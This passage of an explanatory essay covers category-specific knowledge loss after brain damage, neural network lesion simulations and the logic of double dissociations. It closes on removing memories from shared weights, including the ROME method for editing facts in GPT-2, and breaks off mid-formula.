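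JBR had lost most of the knowledge that distinguishes one plant or animal from another, but he still knew most of what they share. In the test with 96 items, he could hear the name of a living thing and say what general kind of thing it was 90 per cent of the time. For "daffodil", he answered "plant".

By 2003, researchers had reported more than a hundred patients with deficits of this kind, most of whom had more trouble with living things. In *Semantic Dementia with Category Specificity*, Lambon Ralph, Patterson and colleagues (2003) consider the term "category specificity" a misnomer because none of these patients had an entirely selective loss.

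Some losses are narrower than JBR's. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* (Hart, Berndt and Caramazza, 1985) describes a patient who, after a stroke, had great trouble naming fruits and vegetables but performed normally on a large set of other tests of words and meanings. The patient may have lost access to the names rather than knowledge of the foods. Hart and colleagues argue that naming a thing and recognising its name rely on separate processes.

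A patient known as EW had difficulty naming animals but much less difficulty naming fruit, vegetables or objects, according to *Concepts and Categories*, a 2009 review by Mahon and Caramazza. The trouble clearly went beyond names, because EW also did badly on questions such as whether a whale has legs, and on telling pictures of real animals from pictures of imaginary ones. EW had no difficulty with similar questions about other kinds of thing. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* (Caramazza and Shelton, 1998) made this case central to its argument about how the brain organises knowledge. Another patient, APA, had lost knowledge of people and could rarely name a famous person, but had no problem recognising faces as such.

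### Are living things simply harder?

Most people see chairs every day and crocodiles rarely, and a drawing of a crocodile is usually more detailed than one of a chair. If an experimenter picks pictures at random, the living things will tend to be less familiar and more complex, and their names less common. A patient whose knowledge had faded equally for living and nonliving things would then fail on more of the living things and appear to have lost only their knowledge of living things.

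This explains at least some of the reported effects. In one group of nine patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean, only one patient still showed a category effect after the researchers controlled for word frequency, familiarity and the age at which people learn the words. Gale, Irvine and colleagues controlled for similar factors when they compared 28 people with Alzheimer's disease with 24 healthy people, and found parallel naming patterns in the two groups. Healthy people often name simple drawings almost perfectly, which can hide that some categories are harder for them too. Marques, Raposo and Almeida discuss a related proposal that part of the difficulty arises while the brain is working out an object's shape, before it gets to the meaning.

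In other cases, the difference between categories remains after such checks. Warrington and Shallice tested SBY on drawings that healthy people had rated for familiarity. SBY identified 60 per cent of the objects, 25 per cent of the foods and 13 per cent of the animals, and the differences between objects and the other two groups remained after a statistical adjustment for familiarity. The food result is particularly hard to explain by unfamiliarity, because healthy people rated foods as the most familiar group when the researchers compared words of equal frequency.

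JBR still did worse with living things when other researchers retested him in the 1990s with better-matched items. Farah and two colleagues studied two people with head injuries and accounted for each item's visual complexity, familiarity, name frequency and similarity to other items. Whether an item was living still helped to predict whether the patients would recognise it.

Mahon and Caramazza add that some pairs of patients have shown opposite deficits on the same materials. Even if the living things were harder than the objects, that wouldn't explain why one patient in each pair did worse on the objects. They cite a 2003 review by Capitani and colleagues, which found that most known deficits affect living things. Greater difficulty may have inflated that majority, but it doesn't explain every case.

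### Three explanations

The most direct explanation is that the brain has a separate system for each of a few categories. Caramazza and Shelton argue that evolution produced these systems because recognising certain things quickly helped our ancestors survive. The candidate categories are animals, plants, other people and possibly tools. On this view, a lesion can remove much of what someone knows about animals because that knowledge depends on its own brain tissue. This doesn't imply that knowledge of a single kind of animal, such as dogs, also has its own tissue.

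Warrington and Shallice preferred to divide knowledge into sensory and functional types. People tell a strawberry from a raspberry by fine differences in colour, shape and texture. Chalk, crayons and pencils can look quite different, but people distinguish them mainly by what they are used for and which surface they write on. If the brain stores the two types separately, damage to the sensory store will most impair knowledge of living things and foods. This would also explain why JBR had trouble with cloth and precious stones, since people mainly use sensory qualities to tell silk from cotton or a ruby from an emerald. Warrington and Shallice admitted that his scores for musical instruments and body parts did not fit so well.

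The last explanation is that categories emerge from correlations between features, so the brain does not need a separate store for animals or any other category. Animals with beaks usually also have wings and feathers, and a memory system that learns such regularities will represent different birds by similar patterns. Damage that disturbs one of these patterns is likely to disturb the others too.

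If Caramazza and Shelton are right, knowledge of animals exists as a separate part that a surgeon could look for. Under either of the other explanations, a surgeon could remove much of that knowledge even if there were no such part.

### A network with no place for categories

Farah and McClelland built a network to test whether damage to one type of knowledge could look like the loss of a category. They began with dictionary definitions of the things in JBR's picture test. Twenty-one students underlined every word about a thing's appearance, and another 21 underlined every word about what it does or is for. Definitions of living things averaged 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Definitions of nonliving things averaged 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. As Warrington and Shallice had supposed, the definitions of living things were mainly about appearance,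 but those of nonliving things also had more visual descriptions than functional ones.

The network has 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, and 80 semantic units that represent what a thing is like. Sixty of the semantic units are visual and 20 are functional, close to the overall ratio in the students' answers. The name and picture units are connected only through the semantic units. No unit stands for "living" or "animal".

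Farah and McClelland then made up ten living and ten nonliving things, each a random pattern of +1s and −1s. The two groups differed only in how many semantic units of each type they used. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. The network learned to produce a thing's name and meaning from its picture, and its picture and meaning from its name.

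After training, they destroyed semantic units at random and tested the network again. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so random answers would be correct about one time in twenty.

| Semantic units destroyed | Living things, proportion correct | Nonliving things, proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% of visual units | 0.86 | 0.91 |
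| 80% of visual units | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 99% of visual units | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 80% of functional units | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 99% of functional units | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Removing almost all of the network's visual units reduced its accuracy on living things to chance, but it still got most of the nonliving things right. It lost the category of living things even though it had no separate store for them. Damage to the functional units instead impaired its performance on nonliving things and caused no errors on living things.

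Removing the visual units leaves a living thing with about two of its 18 semantic units, or 12 per cent, and a nonliving thing with 42 per cent. Removing the functional units leaves a living thing with 88 per cent and a nonliving thing with 58 per cent. These unequal shares roughly explain the category deficits. The deficits also appeared in four other versions of the network, including one with 40 visual and 40 functional units.

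### Why function goes too

Many patients who have forgotten what animals look like have also lost functional knowledge about them, such as the fact that cows give milk. A simple division between sensory and functional knowledge seems to imply that the functional knowledge should survive. One man in a 1988 study could identify only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions of what they do or what people say about them, although healthy people found the descriptions easy. He did even worse with descriptions of the animals' appearance.

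Farah and McClelland's network shows how damage confined to visual knowledge could cause both problems. Each unit needs input from the units connected to it to reach its proper value, and it adjusts its activation to that input on each of ten cycles. The two functional units of a typical living thing normally get much of their support from its 16 visual units. Without that support, the functional units may settle at the wrong values even though they are undamaged.

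The researchers measured this by comparing activity in the functional units before and after the damage, on a scale where the intact network scores 1. Destroying 99 per cent of the visual units reduced the score to 0.65 for living things and 0.81 for nonliving things. Functional knowledge of living things suffered more because so little other knowledge was left to support it. Trying to remove only the network's knowledge of how animals look would therefore also damage its knowledge of how they behave.

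The network's perfect score on living things after functional damage was misleading. On the same measure, applied to all the semantic units, the damage reduced the score for living things from 1 to 0.40, hardly higher than the 0.36 for nonliving things. The damage had greatly altered a category that seemed untouched when judged by the output standard. This doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the knowledge had gone, because the measure falls when activity becomes weaker as well as when it becomes wrong. The network could still choose the right name because the altered pattern remained closer to the right one than to the other 19.

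Damage to the network can also block access to a category from words but not from pictures. TOB, another patient of McCarthy and Warrington, identified 94 per cent of living things from pictures but only 33 per cent from their spoken names, compared with 98 and 89 per cent for objects. Farah and McClelland produced a similar pattern by cutting the connections from the name units to the visual semantic units. With all of them cut, the network got every picture right, 80 per cent of the names of nonliving things, and none of the names of living things. All 80 semantic units were still there, so anyone who tested the network only with words would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was lost.

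### Does the network fit the patients?

Mahon and Caramazza derive three predictions from the network and think that patients contradict all of them. If damage to visual knowledge causes the deficits, it should affect knowledge of all living things, because that knowledge depends heavily on appearance. But EW had trouble with animals and not with fruit or vegetables, while other patients have the reverse problem. *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy* (Siri, Kensinger and colleagues, 2003) describes JP, who was examined after encephalitis and surgery on his left temporal lobe. He had severe trouble with fruits, vegetables and musical instruments. His knowledge of animals and birds was better preserved, though not consistently.

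Patients with a deficit for living things should also know less about how those things look than about what they do, since the damage affects the network's functional units only indirectly. Some patients show this difference, but JBR, whose case inspired the theory, did equally well on both kinds of question when other researchers retested him. At least six other recent patients with the same kind of deficit also lacked the expected difference, according to Lambon Ralph and colleagues.

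Anyone who has lost mainly visual knowledge should do worst with living things. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe five people with semantic dementia who knew less about the sensory properties of things than about their functions and associations. None of them had particular trouble with living things.

Defenders of the theory have responded by dividing sensory knowledge further. Cree and McRae, for instance, sorted the properties that people list for familiar things into nine types, including colour, movement, taste and smell. Fruits and vegetables scored highest on colour and taste, and animals scored high on movement. Damage to knowledge of colour might then explain why some patients have trouble with fruit. But Mahon and Caramazza cite patients who have trouble with fruit and vegetables without a special problem with colour, and others who have lost knowledge of colour without a special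 problem with fruit.

Tim Shallice and a colleague also argued that brain damage that impairs knowledge of living things should impair knowledge of materials, drinks and other things that people identify mainly by their sensory qualities. In *Category-specific semantic deficits do not reflect the sensory/functional organization of the brain*, Laiacona, Capitani and Caramazza (2003) tested this on a patient who, contrary to the prediction, had lost knowledge of living things but kept knowledge of those other categories. They consider the result compatible with both the evolved-domains and correlated-features explanations.

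The theory that the brain evolved separate systems for certain categories also has trouble explaining some cases. JBR and JP both did very badly with musical instruments, and nobody supposes that natural selection gave us a system for those. A defender can reply that encephalitis damages large areas and so may affect several systems at once. That is plausible for any one patient, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory could then account for almost any mixture of losses.

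Together, these cases are strong evidence that human memory doesn't have just one visual and one functional store. But the network still shows that damage to a system with no category store can reduce performance on one category to guessing while most of another survives. A category deficit alone therefore can't establish that the brain stores that category separately.

### Damage scattered everywhere

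Farah and McClelland damaged one type of unit at a time, much as a stroke or an infection may destroy one area. Alzheimer's disease causes more widespread and patchy damage, but some patients also seem to lose one category more than another. Devlin, Gonnerman and colleagues (1998), in *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage*, built a network in which each type of feature had its own region but categories did not. Both localised and scattered damage produced category deficits, mainly because natural kinds and artefacts differ in how their features are correlated.

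Correlated features survive more damage than isolated ones and then disappear together. A small calculation, separate from their simulation, shows why. Suppose that damage destroys half of all features at random, and that the network can infer that something has wings as long as it retains the wings, feathers or beak feature. It then loses the wings only if all three are destroyed, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent, while a feature with no such partners is lost half the time. When the damage rises to 90 per cent, the probability of losing all three rises to about 73 per cent.

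The category that is more impaired can therefore depend on how far the disease has progressed and which units are lost. Devlin and colleagues found that their network produced different patterns in different simulated patients, and that its predictions about the course of the disease agreed with existing patient data. If they are right, a disease can impair knowledge of one category more than others even though the damage is random and the brain has no separate store for that category.

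### Losing detail first

Semantic dementia, by contrast, typically affects knowledge of all categories of things, whether researchers test patients with words, pictures or objects. The front and lower parts of both temporal lobes shrink, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, while their perception, grammar and sense of direction remain largely intact. *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) calls the condition the clearest evidence of a relatively pure loss of meaning.

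Patients do lose knowledge in a pattern, though, remembering the general properties of things longer than the specific ones. They also often call a thing by the name of something similar but more familiar. Someone might still know that a zebra is an animal and can move, but call it a horse.

Rogers and colleagues explain this with a network that has visual units, verbal units and a single layer of semantic units between them. The visual units represent properties such as being round, and the verbal units represent names and statements such as "can fly". The semantic units have no assigned meaning, so the network develops its own patterns across them as it learns to produce a description from a picture or an appearance from a name. Things with similar properties tend to acquire similar patterns. If damage slightly distorts the pattern for a canary, it may resemble the pattern for another bird.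 The network can still answer correctly that a canary flies, but it may get the name or colour wrong.

Fine distinctions are the easiest knowledge to remove from a shared layer like this, and even untargeted damage can remove them. Removing knowledge of birds while keeping knowledge of every other animal would be much harder, because birds share much of their pattern with other animals. Such general losses are common in semantic dementia, which led Rogers and colleagues to suggest that one fairly uniform system in the temporal lobes supports most of our knowledge of meaning.

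KH, one of the exceptions, took the same naming test three times over a year. The scores were 91, 91 and 81 per cent for the 32 man-made things, and 75, 63 and 50 per cent for the 32 living things. A matching test with the same items showed a similar divergence. Lambon Ralph and colleagues found that KH's difficulty with living things remained when they controlled for familiarity and word frequency. The five patients they used for comparison had a similar overall degree of impairment but no such difficulty.

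The location of the damage might explain some of these differences. Deficits for living things usually follow damage to the temporal lobes, often including the inner parts, while deficits for man-made things more often follow damage to the frontal and parietal lobes. Semantic dementia mainly affects the outer and lower parts of the temporal lobes. MF had perhaps the clearest category deficit of any patient with that disease, and still scored in the normal range for nonliving things at the first two test sessions. But MF also had unusually severe shrinkage of the inner temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. Lambon Ralph and colleagues treat the link with the inner temporal lobe as a possibility, because MF, unlike most such patients, also had more damage on the right side than on the left.

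## What does a double dissociation prove?

JBR could identify objects but hardly any living things, while VER did better with living things than with objects. Neuropsychologists call such a pair a double dissociation, because each patient has lost an ability that the other has kept. Many have treated double dissociations as the best evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind. If they are right, knowledge of living things depends on its own part of the mind, which JBR's illness damaged.

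### From opposite deficits to separate parts

Evidence from one patient proves much less. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities depend on the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, brain damage impaired Lashley's rats more in difficult mazes than in simple ones.

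The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight, and he wanted to know whether this tissue served vision in particular. Showing that the damage spared touch would not be enough, since the visual task might simply be easier to disrupt. Teuber therefore also looked for damage elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight. He called the two results together "what is needed for conclusive proof". If the visual task were only easier to disrupt, damage that impaired touch should impair sight as well.

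*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) says that cognitive neuropsychologists later adopted the test but dropped the requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. They also used it to draw conclusions about the mind, which they took to consist of modules that work somewhat independently. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that readers have one module for whole words and another for spelling rules.

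A single system can still explain two patients with opposite deficits, however. Suppose two tasks depend on one resource, and scores on both rise with the amount of it a person has. If the two score curves cross, a mildly damaged patient may do better on task 1 and a severely damaged one better on task 2. Tim Shallice, who had helped test JBR, discussed these "resource artefacts" at length in a 1988 book.

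Comparing the patients with each other on each task can rule out explanations based on damage to a single resource. If both tasks depend on one resource and patient A does better than patient B on task 1, then A has more of that resource and must do at least as well as B on task 2. But on similar though not identical matching tests, JBR did better than VER on objects and VER did better than JBR on animals, which different amounts of damage to one resource can't easily explain.

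Shallice also listed systems without modules that could produce opposite deficits. The visual cortex, for instance, contains a map of the visual field. Damage to different places on the map can blind a person to different parts of the scene, even though the map is continuous. But he knew of no properly distributed network in which two lesions had caused a strong double dissociation.

### Concrete and abstract words

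CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words correctly, while PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words correctly. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so this pair isn't a resource artefact either. The obvious conclusion is that the brain handles concrete and abstract words separately.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged that conclusion with a network that has no separable components but can still show both deficits. Plaut and Shallice had trained the network for *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Each word's meaning was a pattern over 98 features. Concrete words had 18.2 of these features on average, and abstract words had 4.7. The difference reflects a theory that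 people can say more about something concrete, such as a tent, than about something abstract, such as a fact.

The letters of a word activate ten hidden units, which activate the meaning units, and further layers turn the meaning into speech sounds. Ten more units, called clean-up units, receive the pattern of meaning and send signals back to it. They pull a roughly correct pattern towards the exact one. The researchers cut connections at random, 50 times for each place and severity, and averaged the results:

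| Reader | Concrete words correct (%) | Abstract words correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 20% of connections from letters cut | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| Network, 70% of connections from letters cut | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Network, 20% of connections to clean-up units cut | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Network, 70% of connections to clean-up units cut | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| Patient PW | 67 | 13 |
| Patient CAV | 36 | 55 |

Plaut and Shallice attribute the difference to the number of features. A concrete word has enough features to drive the clean-up units strongly, so the network can repair the word's meaning after damage to the path from the letters. An abstract word gets little of this help and depends mainly on that path. Severe damage to the clean-up connections therefore does more harm to concrete words. As this account predicts, concrete words drove most clean-up units close to 0 or 1, while abstract words left them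 near 0.5. Plaut and Shallice also expected the patterns for abstract words to be better organised by meaning before clean-up than those for concrete words, but they found the opposite.

Every word uses both pathways in this network, so no part of it is only for concrete words or only for abstract ones. Someone who saw only the scores and applied the classical reasoning about double dissociations would wrongly infer a separate module for each kind of word.

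Plaut then looked at individual lesions as well as averages. Cutting the connections from the letters usually impaired abstract words more, and cutting those to the clean-up units usually impaired concrete words more. But according to Malharin and colleagues, random damage at either place could occasionally cause either deficit. Two simulated patients with the same amount of damage in the same place could therefore show a double dissociation, so Plaut warned against relying on single cases.

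Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network that had no hidden layer or clean-up units, and so had less scope for a division of labour. Letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to each other. They trained ten such networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. After damage to the connections from the letters, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired performance on concrete words more.

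But they set a low standard for a selective deficit, counting any difference between the two kinds of word in how far the network's output was from the correct meaning. The copies were also fairly alike. The result confirms that random damage in one place can impair either kind of word more than the other, but it doesn't show that any copy had a deficit as striking as PW's.

### What happens in larger networks

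John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached a different conclusion in 1995. They trained networks on a mixture of regular items, which follow a shared rule, and irregular ones. In small networks, damage sometimes removed the regular items and sometimes the irregular ones. Once the networks were large enough, the irregular items went first, whether Bullinaria and Chater removed units or connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them.

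Bullinaria explains the order of loss by how such networks learn. In a reading network, further training on "dint" also improved the pronunciation of "tint", because both words need the same changes to the weights. Training on "pint" worsened it, and training on "comb" made little difference. Regular words thus reinforce each other, so the network learns them sooner and more securely, and it takes more damage before the network mispronounces them.

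Chance can upset this order when an answer depends on only a few connections. Suppose, for simplicity, that two items each have ten separate connections, and that the sturdy item needs at least five of them to survive and the fragile one at least seven. If each connection has a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed, about 6 per cent of lesions will remove the sturdy item and spare the fragile one. If each item instead has 1,000 connections, and the sturdy one needs 500 and the fragile one 700, each will keep about 600, give or take 15 or so. Almost every lesion will then remove the fragile item and spare the sturdy one.

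Bullinaria proposes checking that no single connection contributes much to an answer. In one of his networks with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total for that answer, which can happen because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Cutting one of these connections could reverse the answer. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were this large. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

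Malharin and colleagues' network probably fails this check where they found opposite deficits. Its words have at most four letters, so each meaning unit receives direct input from at most four active units, and losing one connection can remove a quarter of that input or more. The meaning units have many more connections with each other, and damage there gave more uniform results. Plaut and Shallice's layers of ten hidden units and ten clean-up units are also small by Bullinaria's standard. Chance in a small network may therefore explain why damage in the same place sometimes had opposite effects.

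It doesn't explain the average results in the table, which Bullinaria doesn't dispute. In reply to Plaut, he argues that the two pathways contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so it is no surprise that damaging them has opposite effects. He thinks he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the pathways modules, a word he would rather avoid. That is a fair point, but the classical inference was supposed to show what the parts are for, and here it would have given the wrong answer.

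Bullinaria also produced a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network. A 1993 model of the English past tense had lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones, apparently contradicting his work with Chater. In that model the irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often during training, and frequent training protects an item from damage, as regularity does. He trained networks on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, the two kinds of protection roughly balanced. Light damage then removed mostly regular items, and heavy damage removed mostly irregular ones. Removing units shifted the balance at a different rate from removing connections, so by choosing a suitable amount of each, he could produce two damaged networks, one better on regular items and the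 other better on irregular ones.

Languages may produce something like this fine balance, even though it sounds contrived. Irregular words that people rarely use tend to disappear or become regular, so the ones that survive are mostly common. Bullinaria leaves open whether this explains any real patient's deficits.

### A thousand equal lesions

If chance can produce opposite deficits, it matters how often it does so. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network with a single layer of 200 hidden units to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They then made 1,065 damaged versions of it, each missing a random 3 per cent of its connections. The undamaged network already made some errors, so they expressed every score as a percentage of its score.

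Lesions of exactly the same size had very different effects. On regular verbs, the scores formed a skewed bell curve, with moderate impairment in most cases and slight or severe impairment in a few. Some lesions improved performance on a category. When Juola and Plunkett plotted irregular nouns against regular verbs, they found lesions that spared the nouns and impaired the verbs, and others that did the reverse. They conclude that these double dissociations are just the tails of the bell curve.

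They compare this with what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward. Most head injuries cause an unremarkable mixture of problems, and doctors write up the exceptions. A journal reader may therefore see two patients from opposite tails of the distribution and none of the hundreds in between. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, likewise argues that strong dissociations are rare and that researchers have overrated them.

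Small numbers probably account for part of the spread in irregular nouns. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 right, so each noun lost lowers the score by five percentage points. If a lesion gave each of the 20 an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, scores would typically vary by about ten points either way. For the 800 or so regular verbs, the same calculation gives less than two points. The verbs' actual scores ranged from slight to severe impairment, so the verbs can't have failed independently. A lost connection must often have affected many of them together. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training when the network performed worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Scores might vary much less in a larger and better-trained network.

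CAV may be a case from the tail of the distribution. By 1993 researchers had reported more than 30 people with deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people usually read concrete words better than abstract ones, but CAV was the only known patient who read abstract words better. CAV also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, so the pattern was not a chance result on one reading test. But while retesting can confirm that a patient has a certain deficit, it can't show that most people with similar damage would have it too.

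### The best explanation of the evidence

Davies thinks that critics of double dissociation are attacking a rule few neuropsychologists ever relied on, namely that a double dissociation logically entails separate modules. No evidence in any science logically entails the theory that explains it. Lawrence Weiskrantz, an early commentator on Teuber's argument, wrote in 1968 of its "logical insufficiency", and later called it pragmatic "but no less valuable for that". Researchers infer separate modules because modules would best explain the patients' impairments. On this view, the networks matter because they add rival explanations, and researchers then have to judge in each case which explanation fits all the evidence.

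Double dissociations can still rule out particular theories. Davies describes HM, who could no longer form new long-term memories after surgery on his temporal lobes. This is easy to explain if memories must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, since long-term memory then requires everything that short-term memory does and more. A patient with poor short-term memory and normal long-term memory would contradict that theory. Together, the two patients would show that neither ability simply includes the other. This conclusion is weaker and safer than the claim that each ability has its own module.

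Even the weaker conclusion relies on assumptions about the patients. Cognitive neuropsychologists assume that healthy people all have the same mental components, and that damage can remove components but not create new ones. Otherwise, two patients with opposite deficits might differ because their minds were organised differently before the injury or reorganised after it. A patient may also use their remaining components to do a task in a different way.

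Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is more sceptical than Davies. Suppose one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The classical reasoning would wrongly imply that we digest prawns and peanuts with separate systems, when we use the same system for both, apart from some subtle chemical differences. Two tasks could similarly share almost all of their machinery, and damage to the tiny part that only one of them needs would still cause an arbitrarily extreme dissociation.

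The tasks might even use the same parts. Chater imagines someone who normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. An injury to that hand ruins the writing, but the person can still pick fruit with the left. An injury to the legs ruins the fruit-picking, but the person can still write sitting down. The opposite deficits arise only because each task has a different back-up strategy.

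An engineer trying to remove one ability could destroy a tiny part of the system that one task needs and another doesn't. This would stop the first task and leave the second intact, but nearly everything the first task used would still be there. The removal could therefore meet the output standard and fail the recovery standard. Similarly, a clean dissociation in a patient doesn't show how much of the lost ability is gone.

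The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules isn't generally valid. One reason is that increasing a single quantity may help with one task and hinder another. If people differed only in how strongly they tend to add "-ed" to verbs, someone with too strong a tendency would say "walked" but also "goed", while someone with too weak a tendency would say "went" but be unable to produce "walked". Together they would show a perfect double dissociation, despite differing in only one quantity.

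Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", which requires at least three patients or conditions. Between two of them, both scores rise together, and between another two, one score rises while the other falls. No single quantity can produce this pattern if each score always moves in one direction as the quantity increases. The reading network shows this pattern. It read both concrete and abstract words better after losing 20 per cent of its connections from the letters than after losing 70 per cent. But it read concrete words better and abstract words worse after that 20 per cent loss than after losing 70 per cent of its clean-up connections. At least two quantities must therefore affect its reading. Here they are the amounts of damage to its two pathways, neither of which is a module for one kind of word.

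### When damage separates nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two things can't be separated because there is no dissociation between them. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, argues that two parts of the mind may have distinct jobs even if damage to one always disrupts the other. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, seems to put things in order, including the sounds of speech. It gets those sounds from part of the temporal lobe, so damage there disrupts its contribution to speech. But it could still order the sounds if something else supplied them, and there is evidence that it also helps to order actions. Bergeron therefore calls one part independent of another if it could do its own job while the other did nothing, as long as it still received suitable input.

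Damage can also separate systems that are not independent in this sense. Some patients have lost the ability to recognise faces but not objects, and others the reverse, although both abilities rely on the same early stages of vision and would fail without them. So neither separability by damage nor independence implies the other.

Damage is also usually crude, which is a further reason for caution. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the affected blood vessel supplies, and modellers often delete connections at random. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys modellers' methods, which also include adding noise and scaling weights, and notes that researchers have often assumed these methods to be equivalent. In Bullinaria's simulations, the network lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavy damage, whether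 he removed units or connections, but the size of the effect differed between the two methods.

The earlier example with 1,000 connections per item shows how misleading random damage can be. The two items shared no connections, yet scattered damage never removed the sturdy one alone. Cutting 501 of the sturdy item's own connections would do so, but someone who saw only scattered damage might conclude that it was impossible.

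Items that share connections are harder to separate, but random lesions can't show that separating them is impossible. If every unit in Juola and Plunkett's network connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 58,000 connections, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to delete 3 per cent of them. Juola and Plunkett tried 1,065, and some of those spared one category and impaired another. Such lesions can occur by chance, which makes single cases unreliable for a neurologist, but an engineer can search for them deliberately and can also adjust a weight slightly instead of deleting it.

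## Can one memory be subtracted from connections that store many?

If a network stores its memories by adding them together, subtracting one should remove it, even though no connection belongs to that memory alone. An example with only two weights can show when this works.

### Two items in two weights

Linear associative memories, which date from 1972, store pairs of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents a cue. To recall a value, the memory multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose item 1 has the key *k*₁ = (1, 0), item 2 has the key *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both have the value 1.

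The simplest way to store the items is to add up their keys, each multiplied by its right answer, which gives the weights (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting *k*₂ then leaves (1, 0), exactly the weights of a memory that never stored item 2. The removal therefore meets the retraining standard, but *k*₂ still produces the answer 0.6.

That 0.6 comes entirely from item 1, whose key resembles *k*₂, much as Network A answered that cats have legs without being taught it.

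To make *k*₂ produce 0 while item 1 still produces 1, an engineer has to set the weights to (1, −0.75), which is an overcorrection. The key (0, 1) has nothing in common with item 1, so a memory that had stored only item 1 would return 0 for it. The overcorrected memory returns −0.75 because the engineer has in effect stored a new item, "the answer to *k*₂ is 0".

Simple addition also stores the items badly, since the weights (1.6, 0.8) answer both keys with 1.6 instead of 1. Networks usually learn by error correction instead. As McClelland (1994) explains in *The Organization of Memory*, this changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the current error. With repeated training on both items, the weights settle at (1, 0.5), and both answers are right. But subtracting *k*₂ from these weights ruins item 1:

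| Weights | How they arise | Answer to item 1 | Answer to item 2 | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Item 2 never stored | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | Item 2 forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| (1, 0.5) | Both items learned by error correction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, −0.3) | *k*₂ subtracted from (1, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (0.625, 0) | All changes from training on item 2 reversed | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

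The right amount to subtract from (1, 0.5) is (0, 0.5), but item 2 alone isn't enough to work that out. Item 1 already produces 0.6 of item 2's answer, so learning item 2 only had to supply the rest. If item 1 had a different key, the right amount would be different.

Keeping a record of the training doesn't solve this. If the weights start at zero, the changes made while training on item 2 add up to (0.375, 0.5). Reversing them leaves (0.625, 0), as the last row shows, and item 1 is now wrong. This happens because training on item 2 had made part of the weight change that item 1 needed, so item 1 needed less training of its own. With simple addition, reversing the recorded change removes an item exactly.

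### Treating a transformer layer as a memory

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains attention heads and a small two-stage network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated the MLP's second stage as a linear associative memory in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. That stage's input is the key, and its output is the value, which is now a list of numbers instead of a single number.

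To choose a layer, they gave the model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name. They then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer, "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts, MLPs in the middle layers had the most effect at the last token of the name. Restoring one raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. (Whether finding a fact this way helps anyone to edit it is a separate question.)

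Their editing method, ROME, can then move the Space Needle to Paris. It computes a key *k*ₑ by averaging the layer's keys for "Space Needle" over texts with different beginnings. Next it searches for a value *v*ₑ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the layer's weights *W* to

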